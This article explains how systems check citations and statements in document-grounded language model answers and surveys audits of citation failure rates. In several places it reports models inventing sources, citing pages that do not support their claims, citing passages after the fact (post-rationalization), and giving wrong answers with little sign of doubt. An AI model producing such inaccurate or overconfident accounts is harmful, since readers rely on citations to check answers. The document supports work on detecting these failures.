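# Flagging unreliable citations and statements in language model answers based on documents

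## What exactly is checked in an answer that cites documents?

Many AI systems answer questions from a set of documents and cite those documents in their answers. Examples include company assistants that answer from the staff handbook and search tools that turn dozens of web pages into a report with links. Citations let readers check the answer, but some cited passages do not support the sentence they are attached to, and some sentences are false. A reliability flagging program examines the finished answer, estimates how likely each citation and each statement is to be accurate, and marks the doubtful ones for the reader.

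### How a system builds a grounded answer

A grounded answer is one that a language model writes from documents supplied to it, usually with citations. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. In the most common design, a search program first picks out passages from the source documents that look relevant to the question. The system then gives the model the question and the passages, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that 58% of the methods using outside documents retrieve first and write afterwards. Another 18% write first and then search for documents that match. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents directly.

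Retrieval alone does not produce citations, so the developer has to add a way to produce them. OpenAI describes the usual method in a guide for developers. The developer divides the sources into citable units, gives each a fixed identifier, and instructs the model to write the right identifier between special markers after the text that the unit supports. A second program finds the markers in the output, looks up the identifiers and turns them into links. A unit can be a whole document, a paragraph-sized block or a range of lines. OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems, because a link to a whole handbook leaves the reader a lot to search, and line ranges are harder for the model to cite correctly.

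A statement here means one checkable assertion in the answer (many papers say "claim"), and a citation means a pointer from a statement to the passage or document said to support it. When a model writes a citation as part of its answer, it predicts the identifier word by word, as it does the rest of the text, without comparing the statement with the cited passage. A verifier is a model or program that makes this comparison and judges whether the passage supports the statement.

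### Why citations and statements need separate estimates

In an invented example, an assistant answers questions about a company's parental leave using three handbook pages. Its answer makes three statements, with four citations in total. We assume for now that the handbook is up to date, so its contents determine what is true.

| Statement | Cited source | Relevant content of the source | Citation accurate? | Statement accurate? |
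|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: "Employees get 16 weeks of paid parental leave" | Source 1 | 16 weeks of leave, of which 12 are paid | No | No |
| S2: "It applies from the first day of employment" | Source 2 | Six months' service required | No | No |
| S3: "The policy was revised in 2025" | Source 1 | A revision date in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| S3 (second citation) | Source 3 | No date | No | Yes |

The statement about 16 weeks drops a qualifier, and an employee who relied on it would expect four more weeks of pay than the company offers. Source 2 contradicts the statement about the first day. The statement about the revision is true and source 1 supports it, but a reader who opens source 3 first will find no date there and may conclude that the assistant made it up.

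One score for the whole answer would not show any of this. Even with one score per sentence, a high score for the revision statement would hide the bad citation of source 3, and a low score would cast doubt on a true statement. The reader also needs to respond differently to the two faults, by finding another source if a citation is bad and by not acting on a statement if it is false, however many sources it cites.

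Some statements have no citation to score. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* lies in a coma. The answer has several citations for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for the length of the coma, three months. A system that checked only citations would miss that uncited claim. The evaluation in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) therefore also tests whether a sentence needs a citation. It requires citations for numbers, comparisons and concrete factual claims, but not for transitions or restatements of the question.

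### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Research papers and product descriptions use "accurate", "grounded" and "faithful" for several different properties. Most of the confusion goes away once four questions are kept apart:

1. Does the cited source exist, and does it open?
2. Does the passage support the statement?
3. Is the statement true?
4. Did the model actually use the passage when it wrote the statement?

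The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. In a closed collection such as the handbook, a program can compare each identifier in the answer with the list of identifiers that the model received. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model not to invent identifiers, and its guide also advises developers to validate citations before displaying them. On the open web, a program can request the page. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) counts a link as accessible if the server returns the standard success code, a check that uses no language model. A failed request doesn't prove that the address was invented, because a paywall, a timeout or a blocked crawler can also cause one.

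*Attribution Verification for Answers and Summaries Generated from Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a patent application by Jiang, Russell and Pasch (2024), describes a related check in which a system asks a model for quotations from a document and then verifies them against that document. This catches invented wording but would not catch the error about paid leave, because the words "16 weeks" do occur in source 1.

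Support is harder. A passage supports a statement when, read on its own, it establishes the whole statement. The standard account comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who call the property "Attributable to Identified Sources". Let *s* be a sentence in the answer, *c* its context (the preceding text and the time of speaking), and *P* a set of parts of some body of documents. The sentence is attributable if four conditions hold:

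- The system provides *P* along with *s*.
- A reader can interpret *s* in the context *c*.
- The meaning of *s* in that context can be written out as a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that makes sense by itself once the time is fixed.
- A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", with the standalone version in place of *s*.

In the handbook answer, "It applies from the first day of employment" cannot be tested alone, because only the rest of the conversation shows what "it" refers to. The full claim to test is "According to source 2, paid parental leave applies from the first day of employment." Source 2 requires six months' service, so the claim fails.

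Rashkin and colleagues told their human annotators to apply the test strictly. All the information in the output has to follow from the source, and an output that leaves out important context or changes even a small detail counts as not fully attributable. The statement about 16 weeks fails on this rule alone, although most of its words match the source.

Applying a strict standard still takes judgment. One of their examples is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with a source that lists the three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The reader has to add the figures, know which films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Hearers with different background knowledge may well disagree. The example also shows a problem with testing citations one at a time. If the three running times were in separate documents,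 no single document would support the total, and a verifier that read each alone would reject three citations that together are sufficient. For such statements, a system has to test the passages as a set as well.

Designers give automatic verifiers quite different rules. The judge model in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) must reject a statement that adds any detail missing from the document, even a plausible one, and may not use outside knowledge. The citation check in *DEEPRUBRIC* is much looser and passes a citation if the snippet backs some of the statement's key points. The 16-week citation would probably pass under this rule. Two systems' "citation accuracy" figures can therefore measure quite different things, and readers can't compare them without knowing the rule behind each.

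An even looser standard is relevance, meaning that the source covers the same topic. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) run three separate checks on each citation in web research reports: whether the link works, whether the content is relevant, and whether the source supports the specific facts. Separate checks are useful because working links to relevant pages often did not contain the facts. The last check gives a score of zero whether the source contradicts the statement, omits the fact or leaves the matter uncertain. That score is adequate for judging the citation, but it omits information that helps in judging the statement. The contradiction in source 2 is evidence that the first-day statement is false, while the missing date in source 3 is almost no evidence of when the policy changed.

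Whether a statement is true depends on the world as well as on the documents. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging truth; their test takes the source as given and leaves its quality to other measures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes responses that are correct without support in the supplied sources, and responses that are well supported but wrong because the source is wrong. Both can occur in the handbook example if the handbook is out of date. Suppose the company abolished the six-month rule last week and nobody edited source 2. The first-day statement is now true, but its citation still doesn't support it. An assistant that had repeated the six-month rule would have cited its source accurately but made a false statement.

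Several citations that agree do not guarantee that an answer is well supported. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares four answers to one question, all of which give the correct year, 1945. The first relies on two independent sources. The second cites three pages that all derive from a single original, so the extra links add no evidence. The third ignores conflicting evidence, and the fourth cites it as support. A verifier that checks one statement against one passage at a time cannot detect that the three pages share an origin.

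One check is whether the model used the cited passage to produce its answer. A language model can answer from facts it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to the question "What is the capital of Germany?", and one of the retrieved documents contains that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from training and found a match afterwards. The text and the citation are the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one that points to a retrieved document that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also found post-rationalization in search agents whose training rewarded them for correct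 answers.

The word "faithful" is used in different senses. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "faithfulness" for agreement between the output and the supplied text, and "factuality" for agreement with the real world. In that sense, a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected a vaccine is unfaithful if the article reports its approval, regardless of what caused the model to write it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) falls between this usage and one that concerns whether the model relied on the text. It distinguishes faithfulness to supplied context from correctness, and points out that a model can ignore the context and still give the right answer.

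Actual use matters more to some people than to others. An employee who wants to confirm the revision date loses nothing if the model produced it from training, since source 1 contains the date either way. It matters more to the team that runs the assistant, because a model that answers from training may keep giving the old rule after somebody uploads a new one. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that readers struggle to check support for themselves. They also argue that judging faithfulness requires knowing how an answer was produced as well as what it cites. A flag based only on the finished answer and its sources can therefore be used to assess existence, support and, with less certainty, truth, but not actual use.

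### From a finished answer to a flag

A flagging system works in five steps. First, it splits the answer into statements that make sense on their own and pairs each with its citations. Microsoft's *Claimify*, for example, breaks complex text into simple factual statements, and Microsoft's *VeriTrail* then verifies each one separately. Second, a verifier gives each pair a support score from 0 to 1, which is not yet a probability, and another procedure scores the statement itself. Third, calibration uses examples with known outcomes to turn the scores into accuracy estimates, so that items given 0.8 are accurate 80% of the time. Fourth, the system flags items whose estimates fall below a threshold. Fifth, it displays the flags, for example as a coloured mark beside a citation or a warning under a sentence. Some systems delete weak statements instead of marking them, which can leave the reader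 with an empty answer, as tests in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) showed.

The pairing in the first step determines which statements the verifier checks against which sources. The parser that Onweller and colleagues built assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because language models often use one reference for several sentences. If the handbook assistant had written its three statements in a row with a single link to source 1 at the end, this rule would have produced three pairs, and only the one about the revision date would be accurate. If the parser had paired the link with the last sentence alone, the verifier would have found no error in the citation, and the other two statements would have had no source to be checked against.

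Gardner's US patent application 2024296279A1, *Confidence Enhancement for Responses by Document-Based Large Language Models*, describes a system in which one language model extracts requested information from a set of data items. The system then presents citations and a representation of the extracted information in a structured object. For the handbook, that could mean showing the number of paid weeks next to a link to the page it came from. In some versions, a second model produces this object and a third verifies the citations, the representation or both. The system may then generate reliability indicators for either one, based on the accuracy it has determined, so a citation and the information beside it could be marked separately. The abstract specifies no scale, formula or threshold for these indicators. Patent Leaderboard, a website that tracks inventors, lists Gardner under Microsoft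 and gives 4 March 2025 as the date the patent was granted, as US 12,242,522.

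## How often do citations and statements fail?

How much a flag helps depends partly on how often citations and statements fail. If inaccurate citations are rare, an imperfect checker mostly flags accurate ones. Published failure rates range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because the audits count different things. Some count sources that do not exist, others count real sources that do not support the statement, and a few count false statements. Recent products cite real pages that lack the stated fact much more often than they cite invented pages.

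### Sources that do not exist or do not open

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 8.2% of 168,021 links cited by three models with web search were dead. The models answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields. A link counted as dead if the server didn't respond or returned an error other than the code that sites often use to block programs. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

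A dead link may be invented, or it may point to a page that once existed. To tell the two apart, Rao and colleagues looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and labelled a link "hallucinated" if the archive had no copy. For ten systems from 2024 and 2025 that had answered a set of 100 research queries, between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were dead with no archived copy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep-research agent, a program that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations, had the highest rate on both measures. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% had no archived copy.

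Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues let the three models from the first test use a link checker to find and replace dead links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker could not classify 10–20% of the links, mainly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks on automated visitors.

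Invented court cases are a related problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page number. The failure rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the mid-2024 release of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, so newer models were not steadily better. The prompts imitated real filings in which AI had invented cases, which may push the rates up. However, the rates would be higher if they included real cases cited for something those cases never decided.

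Liu and colleagues also counted more than 1,000 real court filings with fabricated citations. This count can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. Their benchmark for testing citation checkers doesn't show how common errors are either, because they planted errors in half of its 1,000 excerpts from legal briefs.

For scientific papers, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for the titles in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references also fail to match, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The team therefore used the unmatched rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

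| Collection | Main content | Estimated invented references |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology papers posted before peer review | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing papers posted before peer review | 0.39% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |

The estimate for 2025 as a whole is 146,932 invented references. The percentages are far lower than the 20–91% in experiments from 2023 to 2025 that asked language models to suggest references. Those experiments counted only references that a model wrote. Zhao and colleagues counted all the references in finished papers, including those the authors had found themselves, and the authors had already had a chance to remove bad ones. Later checks caught few of the rest. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the invented references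 were still in the published version.

### Real sources that do not support the statement

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an early audit of medical answers. The audit covered answers to 800 questions from seven models that are now out of date, and a language model compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 model, lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported.

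*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, explains that a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even a source attached to a different sentence. This scoring is generous, but in that version the models without web access produced working links only 40–70% of the time, so some of their failures came from invented sources.

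Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in certain answers. A sample of 72 answers in the early version contained 330 statements, or 4.6 per answer. If 30% of statements failed independently, about a fifth of answers of that length would be fully supported, but slightly over half of GPT-4o's answers were.

Newer systems still cite pages that lack the facts. Onweller and colleagues, whose three separate checks the previous section described, ran 14 models as deep-research agents on 130 queries. Onweller and colleagues report these results for seven of the commercial models:

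| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page backs the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 also lowered the share of citations with factual support, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6.

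The true support rates may be higher than these. The language model judge had to count uncertain cases as failures. Under the parser's rule for citations at the end of a passage, one link meant for a single sentence could be counted as failing several times. For the topic check, the judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check had the same limit, facts elsewhere on a long page were counted as missing.

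The failure rate can depend as much on the strictness of the test as on the choice of model. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, a language model judged 4,649 citations of real papers and trial records. It rated 37.4% as supporting the statement, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as the wrong paper. The failure rate is therefore 63% if a source must support the whole statement, but 16% if partial support is enough. A second judge put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%.

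Haus Research used a much simpler test in its audit of Perplexity, an AI search engine. According to TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site, Haus put 310 factual questions about 210 technology companies to two Perplexity models, Sonar and Sonar Pro, and published the results on 2 September 2026. For the 1,826 citations attached to sentences containing numbers, a program searched the cited pages for those numbers. Although a citation passed if the page contained any number from the sentence, 34.7% failed.

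That figure combines several faults. Only 1.3% of the links were dead. About one in six of the pages that Sonar cited required a subscription or login, and Haus counted these as failures although a subscriber might find the number there. Of the pages that opened, 16.1% contained none of the numbers. Some of those may be false alarms too, because the program did not run the pages' scripts and so missed any text they load. Haus also scored whole statements, passing those with at least one passing citation, and 14.4% of 872 statements failed.

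Results also varied by type of question. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) gives a pass rate of 82.0% for questions about the number of employees but 44.3% for questions about who runs a company.

In one failure, Sonar gave $20 a month as the price of the cheapest paid plan from Vercel, a web hosting company, but cited a Vercel page that lists the plans without that price. The price is probably right, so only the citation should be flagged.

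Haus is a little-known group, and it tested the models through a developer interface, which may behave differently from Perplexity's consumer app. It has released its full dataset, but its figures are best treated as provisional until someone else repeats the test.

If Haus's results hold up, they also cast some doubt on Rao and colleagues' count of invented links. A quarter of the addresses that Haus looked up had no copy in the Wayback Machine, although very few links in the audit were dead. A missing copy is therefore weak evidence that a page never existed. If a quarter of the real but dead pages cited by OpenAI's agent also had no copy, the agent's share of invented links would be about 1.3% instead of 3.5%.

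*DeepTRACE* is an audit of search engines and deep-research agents. Particle.news' *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims* reports that the audit used a language model to score answers to 303 queries, and found rates of unsupported claims of about 23% for Bing Chat, 31% for Perplexity's search, 47% for GPT-4.5 and 97.5% for Perplexity's deep-research agent. The last rate is far worse than any that Onweller and colleagues measured, and it needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

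### Wrong statements

False statements take more work to count because the auditor has to know the right answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University chose a task whose answers it already knew. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar describe giving eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They then checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

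The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses. In addition, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages, and it often invented the URL even when it named the right article.

The task should have been easy, since the team had picked excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. But Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that most people don't use these tools to trace quotations. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the team ran each query only once. The result measures how well products from February 2025 could trace news articles, and it is a poor guide to how many statements are false in an ordinary answer today.

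An October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined answers about news, which is closer to normal use. According to a summary by Future AGI, a software vendor, 31% of more than 3,000 responses had sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. These are shares of whole responses. A response with ten statements would be included in the 20% if just one had a serious error, so the share of false statements was probably much lower.

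### What rates to expect from current systems

Ranking all these figures together would be misleading because the questions range from tracing quotations to unsolved problems in biomedicine, and the percentages refer to links, citations, statements or whole answers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an evaluation of three deep-research systems, excludes sentences that need no citation before counting mistakes, which also changes the total from which percentages are calculated.

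Which of two products scores higher can depend on the measure. In a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, citations supported 68.7% of Perplexity's sentences and 58.7% of Bing Chat's. However, 72.7% of Perplexity's citations supported their sentence, compared with 89.5% of Bing Chat's. Results also depend on the verifier. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that when five verifiers scored identical answers, the unsupported share ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

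As a rough expectation, an assistant that answers from a closed set of documents should cite almost no invented sources if a program checks its identifiers. The nearest measurement of how often support fails is the 3–18% that Goo and colleagues found when they gave mid-sized open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families a fixed set of retrieved scientific passages.

Failure rates are higher for research on the open web. About 5–10% of links are likely to be dead unless the system checks them. Of the citations that do open, perhaps 10–20% will be plainly wrong, judging by the wrong papers in *OpenBioRQ* and the missing numbers in the Haus audit. If the source has to support everything in the statement, the failure rate rises to roughly 25–60%. No comparable figure exists for false statements, but they are probably much less common than unsupported ones, since many true statements have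 bad citations.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these audits and may do better, although the results so far show no steady improvement from one release to the next. A team that plans to show flags should measure the failure rate in its own system. If it checks 200 randomly chosen citations and finds 20 bad ones, the true rate probably lies between 7% and 15%.

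## How does a system estimate whether a citation supports its statement?

A flagging system has to score every citation in every answer automatically. It splits the answer into statements, looks up each cited source, and gives each pair of statement and cited passage a support score.

### Splitting the answer into statements

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe how Microsoft's *Claimify* produces standalone statements. The program cuts the answer into sentences and gives a language model each sentence along with the question and some neighbouring text. The model then works in three stages:

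1. **Selection:** it discards sentences with nothing to check, such as advice or opinion, and trims the uncheckable parts from mixed sentences.
2. **Disambiguation:** it looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. If readers would probably agree on the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence to make it clear. Otherwise *Claimify* sets the whole sentence aside.
3. **Decomposition:** it turns what remains into one or more standalone claims and puts any words it has inferred from the context in brackets.

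In the handbook answer, "It applies from the first day of employment" would become something like "[Paid parental leave] applies from the first day of employment."

Metropolitansky and Larson tested *Claimify* with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators found a checkable fact in only 63% of the sentences, so a system can skip over a third of them. *Claimify*'s decisions matched the annotators' on 91.8% of sentences, and 99% of its claims followed from the original text. However, the claims covered only 87.6% of the checkable information, so about one piece in eight would never reach a verifier. *Claimify* also set aside 3.2% of sentences as ambiguous. A flagging system should mark these as unchecked, because readers may otherwise assume that a sentence without a flag passed the check.

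Splitting can also remove context that a statement needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a podcast about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

Splitting a statement can also lead a verifier to accept a false one. A program could split the false statement "Employees get 16 weeks of paid parental leave" into "Employees get 16 weeks of parental leave" and "Parental leave is paid." Source 1 supports the first part, and a lenient verifier would pass the second because 12 of the 16 weeks are paid.

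González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, split biomedical answers even more finely, into triples of subject, relation and object. The sentence "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases blood levels of homocysteine, which is a risk factor for heart disease" becomes two triples:

- vitamin B12 deficiency – increases – homocysteine levels
- homocysteine – is a risk factor for – heart disease

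*TripleCheck* compares each triple with the retrieved passages and with a knowledge graph (a database of relationships extracted from papers, patents and clinical trials). It labels the triple as supported by both, one or neither, and adds a warning if either contradicts it.

The second comparison helps to separate bad citations from false statements. González and colleagues used SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with research abstracts and includes human labels for whether each abstract supports its claim. For about 10% of the claims that the supplied text contradicted or did not support, the knowledge graph contained support. One example is the claim about vitamin B12 and homocysteine. In such cases, a system should flag the citation but has little reason to flag the statement.

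Triples leave little room for qualifiers, though. In one published example, a claim that a DNA region regulates a gene "epigenetically" becomes a triple in which the region "regulates" the gene. On SciFact, *TripleCheck* reached an F1 of 0.70, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses cases or raises false ones. Entailment models are a simpler kind of verifier, and two with medical training scored 0.74 and 0.79.

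Research on whether splitting statements helps is inconclusive. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes conflicting results and suggests that splitting helps only if each part gets its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting preserves truth. Even a split that preserves truth can lose what the original sentence implied. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that compound statements left whole sometimes passed when the evidence supported only part of them.

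*The Warrant Gap* (2026) offers a useful compromise by finding evidence for each part of a claim, then scoring that evidence against the full claim. For the paid-leave statement, the system would still compare all of "16 weeks of paid parental leave" with source 1, and the missing qualifier would lower the statement's score.

### Looking up the source

The system also has to confirm that the cited source exists. Document identifiers and web links are easy to check. References to papers and books are harder because the program has to match names, titles and dates against incomplete databases.

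*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The program separates the reference into title, authors, year and identifiers. It then searches the large bibliographic databases Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and can search the web if they return nothing reliable. It accepts a candidate only if its title is similar enough to the one in the reference, based on how many single-character edits would turn one into the other.

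A language model then compares the reference with the candidate's record and gives a score from 0 to 10. Two thresholds convert the score into "exact", "minor" (a real work with some wrong details) or "major" (no matching work). Invented references sometimes include a real link, so a second model call rechecks references whose link opens a paper with a different title. Khajavi and colleagues tested the program on physics references, about two thirds of which they had deliberately corrupted, and it labeled 88.9% of all the references correctly.

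*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduces *CiteTracer*, which compares each field of a reference separately and adds a category for uncertain cases. For example, a page number that no database lists is neither confirmed nor refuted. In a test on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated, *CiteTracer* labelled 929 as fabricated and the other 28 as uncertain.

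That set had no genuine references, so it can't show how often *CiteTracer* flags genuine references by mistake. A second test, in which the program had to read references from PDFs, included 1,015 genuine ones. *CiteTracer* called 69 of them fabricated, compared with 50 for GPT-5.5. Its clearest advantage was on the 245 uncertain references. It classified all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 classified 39 correctly.

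*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison so far, and its results are less encouraging. It tested five tools on 104 hand-checked references, 33 of which had problems, including wrong identifiers, wrong authors and untraceable works.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
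| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

About half of the flags were false for four of the tools, and over two thirds were false for HalRef. HalRef flagged 77 of the 104 references and caught 24 of the 33 problems, about as many as it would have caught by flagging 77 references at random. A larger share of the flags would be false in a document with few bad references. If 10 out of 1,000 references had problems, Hallucinator would produce about 9 correct flags and 390 false ones at the rates measured in this test.

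Badalova and Mayr blame incomplete records, errors in reading PDFs and gaps in the databases. HalluCiteChecker, for instance, searches only three databases, two of which specialise in computing and language research. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references were in a single document.

A tool's catch rate also depends on the type of error. Hallucinator caught 29 of 33 problems in this test but only 283 of 1,156 corrupted references in a test by Li and colleagues. Its verdict depends on titles and authors, and many of those references had a wrong year, venue or identifier instead. Because real works often fail to match, a system should label a failed lookup "source not found" rather than "invented source".

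### Scoring one statement against one passage

Once the system has the source, a verifier compares it with the statement. The verifier is usually an entailment model, a small model trained for attribution, or a prompted language model.

An entailment model learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given a cited passage and a statement, it estimates the probability of each outcome, and the system uses the probability that the passage implies the statement as the support score. These models are small enough to run on a company's own computers. However, many were trained mostly on short texts, and they can process only a limited amount of text at once.

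A small attribution model works in a similar way, but it is trained specifically to judge whether documents support statements. AttrScore-3B, which has three billion parameters, estimates the probability that the passage supports the statement. MiniCheck can process about 2,000 words and punctuation marks at a time.

A system can prompt a general language model with the statement, the source and written instructions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* prompts the model to check whether the specific facts, numbers and dates appear in the source, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them, then to answer 1 or 0 and give a reason. To get a graded score, a developer can ask for a number on a scale instead, or ask several times and use the share of 1s. The written reason can help a reader understand why a citation was flagged.

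All three kinds of verifier use only the finished text. Signals from the model that wrote the answer, such as the probability it assigned to its words, are more useful for judging the statement itself.

In the handbook example, a verifier might give these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Statement | Source | Support score | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks of paid leave | Source 1 | 0.62 | No, only 12 of the weeks are paid |
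| Applies from the first day | Source 2 | 0.08 | No, it requires six months' service |
| Revised in 2025 | Source 1 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Revised in 2025 | Source 3 | 0.21 | No, it gives no date |

The first score is the most troublesome. Source 1 contains the number of weeks and the words "parental leave" and "paid", so a verifier can easily give too high a score to a statement that gets one qualifier wrong. The 0.62 is also not a probability, because nobody has calibrated this verifier.

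Source 2 contradicts its statement and source 3 does not address its statement, but the two lowest scores do not show this difference. An entailment model can distinguish these cases if the system stores the probabilities of support, contradiction and neither, instead of only the probability of support.

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether any verifier works well on every kind of material, using several datasets in which people had judged whether the evidence supported each sentence. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. BERTScore, in the last column, measures only how similar the words of two texts are in meaning.

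| Dataset | Entailment model | *MiniCheck* | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| LFQA (long answers, long evidence) | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engine answers) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short quotations) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. Long evidence may explain the poor result on LFQA, since the model did well on HAGRID, where the answers are about as long but the evidence is much shorter. Another entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, did better on LFQA, reaching 0.72. *MiniCheck* was the most consistent choice overall, although it too was weak on ExpertQA.

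Ding and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 as a prompted judge. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 on the first four datasets, so it avoided the worst failures. However, it cost about 100 times as much as the small models, its scores could change between runs, and it returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items.

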